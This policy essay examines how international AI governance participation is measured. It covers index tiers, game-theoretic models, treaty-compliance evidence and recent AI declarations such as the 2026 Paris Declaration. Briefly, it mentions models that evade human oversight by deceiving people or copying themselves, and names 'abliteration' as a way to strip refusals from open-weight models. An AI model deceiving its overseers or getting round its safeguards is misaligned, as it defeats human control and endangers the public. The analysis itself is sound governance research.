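The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, goes well beyond lists of signatures by assessing how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. It uses 22 indicators, which rest on 130 yes-or-no facts. Each indicator places a country in one of five tiers, S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The researchers describe tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They do not combine the tiers into a total, so there is no overall ranking. They also do not count adopting a rule as carrying it out.

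Indicator 6.1 covers participation in international mechanisms. It uses six facts about each country:

1. It belongs to a specialist international body on AI safety or governance.
2. Since 2024, it has taken part in AI governance through a multilateral organisation such as the UN, the OECD or UNESCO.
3. It is a participating member of SC 42.
4. It has signed a joint international statement, common method or consensus document on AI.
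5. It takes part in joint international evaluations or shares testing protocols.
6. Since 2024, it has hosted an international conference or summit on AI governance.

Indicator 6.2 covers cross-border warnings and exercises. The researchers checked whether a country's computer emergency team belongs to an international network and whether the country has an agreement with another state to share information on AI risks. They also looked for safety notices issued jointly with foreign bodies and for multinational exercises with an AI scenario, both since 2024.

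| Tier | Participation (6.1) | Warnings and exercises (6.2) |
|---|---|---|
| S | All six facts | An agreement, a joint notice and an exercise |
| A | Facts 2 and 3, plus 1, 5 or 6 | An exercise, plus an agreement or a joint notice |
| B | Fact 2, plus 1, 3, 4 or 6 | An agreement, a joint notice or an exercise |
| C | Fact 2, 3 or 4 | Only membership of an emergency-response network |
| D | None of the above | None of the above |

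A country can therefore reach tier A on participation by attending UN or OECD meetings, being a participating member of SC 42 and hosting one conference, without having tested any AI system with anyone else. Of the 64 combinations of the six facts, 14 lead to tier A or S, and six of those 14 include no joint evaluation.

Testing counts for even less in the lower tiers. A country that attends multilateral meetings and signs a joint statement is in tier B. If it joins an evaluation instead of signing the statement, it drops to tier C, because evaluations don't count toward tier B. Few countries are likely to have this record, but the rule shows that indicator 6.1 still rewards presence more reliably than technical work.

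At least 13 of the 24 countries (more than half) reached tier S or A for participation, but at most seven (fewer than 30 per cent) did so for warnings and exercises. Eight of the 24 have their own seat in the Network, the main international group for testing AI, so at least five countries reached the top two tiers for participation without one.

The scoring rules explain part of the contrast. Membership and attendance take a country most of the way to tier A on participation, but no country can reach tier A on warnings and exercises without a practical exercise. Requiring a joint evaluation for tier A on participation would probably narrow the gap. Secrecy also affects the result, because the researchers record "No" when they find no evidence in their listed public sources, and governments have good reasons to keep some warnings and exercises confidential.

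Other results in the assessment make the contrast more believable. About two-thirds of the countries have stable arrangements for setting standards, but only about a quarter have them for reporting AI incidents and near misses. About one-fifth have them for controlling the deployment of AI systems, such as approval rules and powers to suspend a product. Countries seem to find it easier to join committees and write documents than to build systems that operate when something goes wrong, although these measures also use different thresholds.

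Both figures describe only the 24 countries in the sample and shouldn't be read as shares of the world's countries. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income, and only Egypt, Ethiopia and India are lower-middle- or low-income. The researchers chose countries partly because public information about them was available, which favours governments that publish a lot. The sample is so small that one country changes a result by about four percentage points. The assessment can show which arrangements are common or rare among a group of mostly large and wealthy states, and help a government find gaps in its own arrangements. It cannot establish how countries outside the sample behave, or whether joining a forum caused any of the arrangements.

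The producers' affiliations also matter. The writing group came from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference itself. Yi Zeng, who leads AGILE, co-led the work with Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Several other AGILE researchers also took part, so agreement between the two projects is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be. Contributors and commenters included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the French safety organisation SaferAI. Some indicators credit countries for what their companies disclose, which gives the companies an interest in the method. The World Internet Conference also organises international meetings, and hosting such meetings is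 one of the six facts the participation score counts.

None of this makes the results wrong. The appendix lists every fact and tier rule, so critics can see exactly what qualifies a country for each tier. Publishing the evidence behind each country's tiers would also let them check the judgements.

### How governments respond to rankings

The faults in these scores matter more if governments respond to the scores, and the clearest evidence that they may comes from human trafficking. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the yearly report in which the US State Department grades other countries' efforts against trafficking. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and so were countries on its watch list. Kelley and Simmons attribute this to social pressure. A published grade lets journalists, campaigners and other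 governments compare a country with its neighbours, and officials care how their country compares.

AI indices are likely to have a weaker effect than the trafficking report. The United States can restrict some aid to countries with the lowest trafficking grade, while the publisher of an AI index can only embarrass low-scoring countries. The United States also used the trafficking report to press for a specific law, whereas a government that wants a better participation score can choose the easiest act that earns credit, which in AGILE is often an endorsement. What a government does to improve its grade can therefore depend on where the index's producer sets the threshold. Under indicator 6.1, a country in tier B that already attends multilateral meetings and participates in SC 42 could move to tier A by hosting a conference. To reach tier A under indicator 6.2, it would have to hold or join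 an exercise, which might teach its emergency team something.

Rankings may also influence which policies governments consider. In *Global indicators and AI policy*, Erkkilä (2023) compared seven indices, including an earlier version of the Oxford Insights index, and traced where their data came from. The newer AI indices took most of their data from existing measures and closely resembled older rankings of competitiveness, innovation and human capital. Erkkilä argues that they carry a "policy script", a diagnosis of a problem with general instructions for solving it. In this script, AI is a race for talent and data, and ethics and regulation receive much less attention.

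Erkkilä examines what the indices contain and recommend but does not trace any government's decision to a ranking, so their influence on policy is plausible but unproven. The later AGILE index covers laws and ethics more fully, but its assessment of countries' general readiness to govern still draws on eight other indices, including the UN's Human Development Index and the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators. When two rankings place a country near the top, they may both be relying on the same data.

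### The case for simple counts

Simple counts are easier to compile, check and change than more ambitious measures. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI needed 1,351 entries to record seven initiatives for 193 countries, and most of them came from lists of names. The World Internet Conference needed 3,120 judgements for only 24 countries, each with a supporting document. Readers can check an entry in a simple count against the list, and if they disagree with the choice of texts, they can swap one for another and count again.

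Counts are also a good way to show exclusion, as the advisory body's figure of 118 did. A government that is shut out of a forum cannot draft a text, lend an engineer or object to a clause there.

Measuring the depth of participation could even increase rich countries' advantage. Rwanda can endorse a declaration about as easily as the United States can, but would find it harder to lend ten specialists to a testing project. A fair assessment would therefore report access and contribution separately and compare each country's contributions with its resources. Combining everything into one score would bring back the problem that the World Internet Conference avoided by not ranking countries.

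### Measures that would say more

The easiest way to improve a participation score is to include drafting contributions, because some organisations already keep the records. Researchers could count which governments proposed changes and which changes were adopted, but they would also need to read the proposals. A tally of interventions would give Russia, Iran and Singapore equal credit for different kinds of requests during the UNESCO negotiations. Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, and a large majority refused, partly because they had agreed not to weaken the text. Singapore asked who should receive a system's code or data when a serious threat to human rights called for disclosure, which any regulator would have to decide.

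Counting the hours that seconded staff work for a forum would show which governments do its work between meetings. A membership list doesn't show this, because a name on it may represent a full-time engineer or someone who joins two calls a year. Total hours would identify the main contributors, and hours per AI specialist employed by each government would show whether a small country was making an unusual effort. Forums would have to publish both figures in the same format, and governments that contribute little would have a reason to resist.

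For tests, a short record could replace the yes-or-no entry. It would state which systems a country helped to test, what people, data or computing power it supplied, whether the results became public and, most importantly, what the developer did afterwards. A joint test that leads a company to fix a dangerous weakness is worth more than several that produce only a shared press release, but a simple count would score the several tests higher.

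Changes in rules come closest to showing that a forum affected conduct. Researchers would look for a law, regulation or purchasing contract that took its wording from a forum's text, check that the forum's text came first, and find out what developers did differently. They would also need to compare the country that made the change with similar countries that had not joined the forum, because governments often join forums whose rules they already planned to adopt. Each case could take weeks of reading and interviews, so this method is more realistic for a handful of forums than for a yearly table of 193 countries.

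## Why states join, and when a signature carries information

Governments often join forums whose rules they already planned to follow, so joining can look more effective than it is. How much this selection effect matters depends on the problem the forum is meant to solve. Countries' motives for joining hardly matter if they only need to settle on one way of doing something. But if each country would prefer the others to bear the burden, a signature is informative only when signing requires more than an insincere government would accept.

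### Agreeing on a format and slowing a race

Suppose two countries are each choosing a format for reporting AI safety test results. Country X's payoff comes first in each cell, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | Y uses format 1 | Y uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **X uses format 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **X uses format 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Once both countries use the same format, each can read the other's results, and a country that switched alone would drop from 3 to 1. Neither gains by switching alone, so the agreement needs no inspectors. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The two may argue for years before agreeing on a format, because each has companies that already use one.

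Now suppose both countries host frontier developers and are considering whether to make them slow down.

| | Y slows down | Y races |
|---|---|---|
| **X slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **X races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Y slows down, X gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Y races, X gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for X in both cases, and the same is true for Y, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and a joint declaration in favour of slowing down doesn't change the payoffs.

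Shared definitions, incident report templates and methods of measuring computing power resemble the format game, while limits on training, costly safeguards and thresholds above which a developer must stop resemble the race. Many proposals contain some of each. For example, governments that agree on how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon are playing the format game, and their agreement should hold by itself. But one of those governments is in the race when a test goes badly and it has to tell its leading company to shelve a finished model.

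If X's leaders came to think that racing alone would probably end in a disaster at home, they might value it at 2 instead of the 4 in the race table. Slowing down would then be X's best choice as long as Y slowed down too, and X would mainly need reassurance that Y was slowing down. Shared evidence about risk could therefore help even without penalties, if it changed what leaders believed about the payoffs.

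Countries that are still tempted to race can cooperate by threatening to retaliate. In the table, X gains one point by racing while Y slows down, then loses one point in each round that Y races in return. If governments value each round at 95 per cent of the one before, X loses about 1.85 points over two rounds of retaliation, which is enough to deter it. If racing alone were worth 10 points instead of 4, the retaliation would have to last nine rounds.

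Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, worked through the same problem for trade. In their example, two countries charge tariffs of 100 per cent when they have no treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on their model, but the general result is that the more a treaty requires of its members, the more punishment is needed to enforce it.

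An AI race may be harder to restrain than a tariff war. Retaliation is only possible if there are later rounds, and a government that expects the winner of the race to gain a lasting lead may think there won't be any.

### When signing separates the committed from the uncommitted

Let B be the reputational benefit of signing a text, such as praise at home or goodwill abroad. Signing separates committed governments from uncommitted ones only if

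cost to a committed government ≤ B < cost to an uncommitted government.

If the benefit of signing, B, is 5 and the burden is 0.5 for a committed government and 1 for an uncommitted one, both sign, since even the uncommitted government gains 4 on net. An observer therefore can't tell from a signature whether a government is committed.

Suppose signatories that break their promise now face a penalty of 20 if someone detects the breach, which happens with probability p. The uncommitted government's expected cost becomes 1 + 20p. It stays out only if this cost exceeds 5, so p must be above 0.2.

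| Chance of detection | Cost to the committed | Cost to the uncommitted | Who signs when B is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.5 | 1 | Both |
| 10% | 0.5 | 3 | Both |
| 30% | 0.5 | 7 | Only the committed |

The example assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent government. If they wrongly found a breach more than 22.5 per cent of the time, the committed government's expected loss would also exceed 5, and it would stay out too. Inaccurate inspections can therefore deter the governments that would be the best members.

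A joining fee is a poor substitute for inspection because both governments pay the same amount. With these numbers, a fee would separate them only if it were above 4 and no higher than 4.5. Requiring applicants to change their conduct before they join is more useful, because a government that has already changed has little left to do.

Real texts rarely sort governments this cleanly, and Bayes' rule gives the amount that an observer should learn from an imperfect signal. Suppose that 40 of 100 governments are committed, and that 95 per cent of the committed and 85 per cent of the uncommitted sign a declaration. That makes 38 committed signatories and 51 uncommitted ones. The probability that a given signatory is committed is

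(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.85) = 0.38 / 0.89 ≈ 43%.

Before the signature, the observer's estimate was 40 per cent. If the signing rates had been 90 and 10 per cent, the estimate would have risen to 86 per cent.

Refusals are more informative than signatures in this example. Only two committed governments and nine uncommitted ones refuse to sign, so a government that refuses has an 18 per cent chance of being committed. That inference is fragile because governments also refuse texts for reasons unrelated to their commitment. Britain, for example, refused to endorse the 2025 Paris statement but coordinates the Network.

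Governments also sign because others have signed, so a long list of signatories is weaker evidence than its length suggests. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* uses a statistical model to estimate how one state's ratification affects the chances that others will ratify. American ratification of the UN climate convention, for example, affected Russia's probability of joining the same convention and Brazil's probability of joining the treaty against landmines. Some of the estimated effects were negative, so a powerful state's ratification can make others less likely to join.

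### What IMF members did before they signed

Studies of older treaties provide the best evidence on how much of this happens in practice. By the 1990s many scholars of international law had concluded that states nearly always keep their treaties and that enforcement contributes little to this. Downs and colleagues agreed that states usually comply, but argued that this is because states choose which treaties to write and tend to write ones they can keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals but may make no more mistakes than before if it has switched to easier music.

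Downs and colleagues proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many treaties that states complied with were shallow. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. The approach's weakness is that measuring depth requires guessing what would have happened without the treaty. The later START agreement cut nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent with no provision for enforcement, and Downs and colleagues could only suggest that the end of the Soviet system made those cuts less deep than they looked.

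Researchers tested the selection effect with data in a dispute over the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In 2000, Beth Simmons reported that members that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not.

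von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed her data, which covered up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. The share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before they signed, from 70 per cent to 31 per cent. The IMF usually pressed members to remove restrictions first and to accept Article VIII afterwards, so much of the good behaviour came before the promise.

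Von Stein then jointly estimated which states sign and how signatories and non-signatories behave. This allowed for causes that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's real commitment to open markets. She estimated that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect that the usual method attributed to the treaty. Signing made a state 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in its first year without them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII worked mainly as a screen, because the effort of qualifying kept out governments that did not intend to comply.

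Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign sincerely, face an unexpected crisis and keep its promise only because breaking it would damage its reputation. It may also reform early because it plans to sign, in which case some of the improvement before signature is an effect of the treaty. They also objected to von Stein's statistics. One of her variables predicted signature almost perfectly, which makes this kind of estimate unreliable, and much of the gap between the two results came from how each model handled time.

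They matched each new signatory with a similar country that did not sign, based on past restrictions, income, trade and signs of political will such as membership of the world trade system. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1 points, which includes von Stein's figure of 13. Matching also can't rule out unmeasured differences between the countries.

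It seems safe to conclude that Article VIII had some effect and that a plain comparison of members with non-members overstates it. Counts of participation in AI forums usually allow only that comparison.

### Empty promises on human rights

The IMF and the markets can see whether a member restricts payments, but torture is much easier to hide. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) compared treaty membership with conduct in 166 countries over nearly forty years. On a scale from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (rampant torture), countries that had ratified the UN's Torture Convention averaged 2.70, compared with 2.76 for those that hadn't.

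The convention also has an optional clause, Article 21, that lets other states file complaints. Countries that accepted it averaged 2.06, compared with 2.85 for the rest. Hathaway's figures for countries that were at least fairly democratic show how much more informative the clause was.

| Fairly democratic countries | Ratified the convention | Accepted Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| With the least torture | 49% | 42% |
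| With the most torture | 51% | 2% |

Take a group of such countries in which 40 per cent have the best torture rating and the others have the worst. By Bayes' rule, ratification of the convention would move an observer's belief that a country has the best rating from 40 per cent to 39. Acceptance of the complaints clause would move it to 93. (Hathaway counted each country once for every year, so these are averages over time.)

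A commitment can be a good signal of a state's conduct without changing that conduct. The clause may have attracted countries that already did not torture. After controlling for wealth, war, democracy and other influences, Hathaway found that no treaty was reliably associated with better practices and several were associated with worse ones. In full democracies, however, ratification was associated with better practices. She suggests that governments sometimes ratify to relieve pressure for real change, although she also allows that ratification may bring more abuses to light.

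Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found a similar pattern in 153 states between 1976 and 1999. The more of the six core UN human rights treaties a state had ratified, the more it repressed its citizens, even after they controlled for its past repression, income, population and level of democracy. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and its abuses were extreme in 1994 and 1995. The association lost statistical significance when they allowed for differences between years, so the evidence that ratification fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

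Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found, more hopefully, that states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations repressed less. They argue that campaigners use the treaties to shame governments that signed insincerely. This finding also has a selection problem, because governments that repress less probably allow their citizens to join more organisations.

*International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, by Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, reports that states with very bad human-rights records ratify human-rights treaties at rates similar to those of states with good ones. This is the case in which B, the benefit of joining, outweighs the drawbacks for every state.

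Simmons defended human rights treaties in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), arguing that they work mainly through domestic politics. A ratified treaty puts an issue on the national agenda, gives litigants something to cite in court and helps campaigners to organise. She expected the largest effects in countries that are partly democratic or becoming so, because citizens of stable democracies already have most of these rights and citizens of harsh dictatorships cannot safely demand them. On this account, an insincere signature can still matter later if someone inside the country is free to use it.

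### Treaties in general

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) combined the evidence on treaties across all fields. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the researchers went through 24,096 records over a ten-year project, found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make other treaties more effective.

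This supports Downs and colleagues, but it does not establish that adding penalties would make a weak treaty effective. States may accept enforcement mainly where they already want the treaty to work, which would be the same selection effect at an earlier stage. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman write only that enforcement "could" help. The 2022 review also found that successful treaties seemed to work less through slow legal processes than through socialisation and shared norms, which do not obviously require a binding text.

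### Whether weak agreements deepen

Defenders of weak agreements reply that these are a first step. They argue that regular meetings produce data, staff and officials who know one another, and that governments may later accept duties they would have refused at the start. If they are right, two years is too soon to judge an AI declaration by its effects.

World trade rules did deepen. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either side in a dispute could block a ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995, adopts rulings unless every member objects, and authorises retaliation if the offender neither stops nor provides compensation. Downs and colleagues note that members accepted this stronger enforcement together with much deeper cuts in trade barriers, and argue that members would not have made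 the cuts without it. Enforcement weakened in December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. A losing government could then stall a ruling by appealing, since the body could not hear the case.

The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, did not deepen in the same way. Its members reached consensus by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and created no way to enforce the minimal targets that remained. By 1996, according to Downs and colleagues, pollution had increased and fishing fleets were widely ignoring a European ban on long drift nets. A likely reason for the contrast is that a broken trade rule hurts particular exporters, who complain to their governments, while marine pollution hurts many people slightly.

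The Montreal Protocol doesn't clearly support either side. Downs and colleagues classed it as shallow in 1996, but countries have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article from the environmental site Earth.Org. Either the agreement deepened after 1996, or new technology made the cuts cheap. Downs and colleagues accept that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement has.

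Deepening an agreement also takes time. Parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention adopted a protocol on smuggling in 2012, but it entered into force only in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. AI changes a great deal in six years. Downs and colleagues suggest that a quicker route is to admit only states that are unlikely to cheat and let them set stricter rules from the start. They don't know whether forums have to choose between many members and demanding rules, but anyone comparing the ten-member Network with the UN Global Dialogue would recognize the choice.

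### From treaties to non-binding AI texts

The discouraging evidence comes from agreements that require states to give something up. It has little bearing on a shared testing format or a common definition, which states will follow because it is convenient for them.

Human-rights treaties are probably the closest comparison for texts that ask AI developers to hold back, because both are easy to sign and compliance with either is hard to check. Hathaway points out that governments have little reason to police how other states treat their own citizens. But they have a direct interest in checking compliance on AI, because a disaster caused by an AI system may cross borders.

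Signatures on AI agreements are also less informative because most governments have no frontier developer to restrain. They can promise to restrain one without giving anything up, so their signing doesn't show whether they are committed. In a declaration with sixty signatories, the most informative signatures are those of the few governments whose companies would have to change their plans.

Ministers can also endorse a summit declaration without asking a parliament for approval. Simmons and Hopkins argue that ratifying a treaty usually takes more political support than announcing a policy, and that needing this support is part of what makes ratification credible. An endorsement should therefore be a weaker sign than ratification that a state intends to comply, and ratifying a human rights treaty is already a weak sign.

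There is less direct evidence on non-binding texts. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examined the effects of the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad in four high-income countries. Eleven months after adoption, most of the people interviewed knew of no significant change in policy or regulation that resulted directly from the code, and the findings were much the same after four years. Interviews in four countries can't establish whether non-binding texts work in general, but the case resembles the race to build AI because governments that followed the code would give up something useful to them while their competitors might not.

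The control of oil pollution from tankers is a better model. From 1954 to 1978 international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks. A ship without the right certificate could be barred from port or detained there, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues cite research that found almost perfect compliance, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

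Inspectors had struggled to catch ships discharging oil at night, but they could check a ballast tank in harbour. Governments with large markets could do something similar with AI by refusing models that lacked an agreed test certificate, whether or not a treaty required one. The certificate would be the hard part, because a model's dangerous abilities are much less visible than a ballast tank.

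## Government declarations and whether they are carried out

Governments have issued six prominent declarations on AI since 2023, five of them from summits or leaders' meetings. None has produced anything like a tanker's certificate, which an inspector can ask to see and a port can enforce.

| Text | Governments endorsing | Notable absences | Most specific promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
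| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | Support an international research network on frontier AI safety | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Work on proposals for shared risk thresholds | Before the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| 2025 Paris statement | 64 countries | United States, United Kingdom | A platform for AI in the public interest | None |
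| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries, plus two international organisations | None of the leading AI countries | A voluntary collection of shared tools and benchmarks | None |
| 2026 Paris Declaration | Nine countries | United States, China | Publish test findings in a standard format; developers to build shutdown mechanisms | None |

None of the five declarations names anyone to check whether the signatories keep their commitments. Only the first two set a deadline for meeting a commitment.

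### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park and persuaded both the United States and China to endorse a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Endorsement by both countries was the main achievement, because the declaration commits its signatories to little. Under it, each country would develop its own policies, which may differ from those of the others.

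The governments did meet again, in Seoul in 2024, and the ministers were more precise. They described two severe dangers: a model that gives real help to someone building chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. They promised to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the levels of risk that a model should not pass without adequate safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the statement.

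With a shared threshold, a developer would know when to stop, so the Seoul promise came closer to a coordinated safety standard than any other summit text. The 2025 Paris statement contains no thresholds. It commends the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary pledges companies made there, but it is mostly about access, jobs, energy use and development.

The two governments that refused to endorse the Paris text had very different complaints, although a participation score counts both refusals the same way. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

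India held the next summit, in New Delhi, and its foreign ministry published the declaration with the names of two international organisations and 86 countries, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration describes its initiatives as voluntary. One is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. The declaration calls security important and points to voluntary measures led by industry.

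The American government could therefore endorse the New Delhi text without changing the policy that led it to refuse the Paris one a year earlier. An index that counted both texts would still show the United States becoming more engaged.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported. France was not among the first signatories, but it hosted the next declaration seven weeks later.

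The UN Security Council discussed AI two days after the Call came out, and the 2026 Paris Declaration lists both events among the efforts that helped prepare for it. The Call therefore had a small effect, which was to help produce another text. Showing a larger effect would require finding a government that tightened its supervision of a developer and had not already planned to.

### Who signed the 2026 Paris Declaration

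President Emmanuel Macron chaired the meeting on 9 November 2026, and about 50 people joined by video. The Élysée's version of the text is titled *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government's version has a different title.

The lists of signatories also differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six of these governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, the same nine plus the Japanese developer Sakana AI. It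 also lists four civil society signatories, including LawZero, the safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements and still being updated, which probably explains the three extra governments but not why Sakana AI is on only one list. Anyone compiling an index would have to choose a list and a date, and Britain's score would depend on that choice. Britain's own notice, the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), describes what the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Macron about AI but does not mention signing anything.

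The wording also varies between versions. The French and Dutch versions call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", while the Canadian version leaves out verification. Governments might be expected to choose their words most carefully on that subject, but the difference has little practical effect because the word appears in the preamble and the commitments that follow don't make anyone responsible for verifying.

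The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, nevertheless took part in the discussion. Washington already had a separate arrangement with the industry. In late September, the heads of leading technology companies had signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The European Union, Germany, India and South Korea are not on either list of signatories.

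These absences limit what the declaration can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft made promises in Paris that their own government has not committed to requiring of them. Most of the nine governments have no frontier developer to restrain. Among the companies, Hugging Face mainly runs a platform for sharing models and Synthesia makes AI-generated video, so a promise about controlling the most powerful models restricts them less than it restricts OpenAI.

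### What the signatories promised

The first of the declaration's three commitments is a common framework, built on existing ones, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

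An outsider could easily check whether the repository exists and whether two developers' results follow the same format, but not whether a developer had withheld an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive, because the declaration leaves that judgement to whoever holds the findings. Requiring developers to list every test they ran, even where they withhold the result, would solve much of this problem.

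In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on the country, because a company can comply without doing anything new where the authorities have not set or recognised any standards.

Developers make several promises of their own:

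- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements.
- They will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- They will work towards clear internal governance with independent oversight.

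The shutdown promise is the most interesting of these because it covers models that a company has not released. Many rules apply only when a product goes on the market, but a model could do harm inside the company before then. However, the declaration doesn't specify when a developer must use the shutdown mechanism, so a company could install one, never agree to any condition for using it, and still keep its promise. Even checking that the mechanism was installed would require an inspector with access to the company's systems.

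The promise on outside evaluation commits developers to much less than it appears to. A developer that already gives a few chosen evaluators access for a few days is acting consistently with existing arrangements, and can decide that more would not be appropriate. When Macron announced the result on the day, he described commitments "from all" to better independent and public evaluation of risks, which is firmer than the text the developers signed.

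Users can remove the safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download. One technique, "abliteration", edits the weights so that the model stops refusing dangerous requests. The declaration's signatories acknowledge this risk and call for attention to it while preserving the benefits of open models, but they do not say how to do both.

The opening sentence of the third commitment commits the signatories to share information, report incidents and develop early warning, but the details that follow are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious ones, and they will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text does not define a serious incident or set a time limit for reporting one. If a company told a government about a loss of control six months late, it would be hard to identify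 which clause had been broken.

In the declaration, governments plainly commit to offering secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees of AI companies. This may be the easiest of its promises to verify. A researcher could look for the channel, ask who may use it and read the law that protects whistleblowers from retaliation.

Governments also recognise that the law should settle who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, but they do not promise to pass such a law.

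### Whether more signatures meant weaker words

Negotiators have a reason to soften a text as more governments join, since each new government may object to something. The Bletchley and 2026 Paris declarations are a reasonable pair for testing whether this happens, because both deal with frontier AI but Bletchley had about three times as many governments.

| Subject | Bletchley: 28 countries and the EU | 2026 Paris Declaration: nine countries |
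|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers bear a strong responsibility for it; countries develop their own metrics and tools | Governments, researchers and developers commit to one common framework |
| Openness | Signatories encourage developers to be open about how they will handle dangerous capabilities | Developers commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Outside evaluators | No promise | Developers support them where appropriate |
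| Shutting a model down | No promise | Developers commit to build the means |
| Incidents | No reporting promise | Signatories commit to share information, with no time limit |
| Next step | Another summit in 2024 | No date |

As expected, the smaller group's text has stronger wording on every subject except the next step, but two other differences could also explain this. In the three years between the texts, models became far more capable and governments had more reason to worry. And companies signed the Paris text themselves, so it could say what developers "commit" to do, whereas governments at Bletchley could only encourage them.

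The Seoul statement helps to separate these explanations. It was more specific than the Bletchley declaration, even though it came only six months later, had nearly as many signatories, and was not signed by any companies. The most important change in membership was that China did not sign. The wording may therefore depend more on which governments sign than on how many do, although officials had also had six more months to work on the subject.

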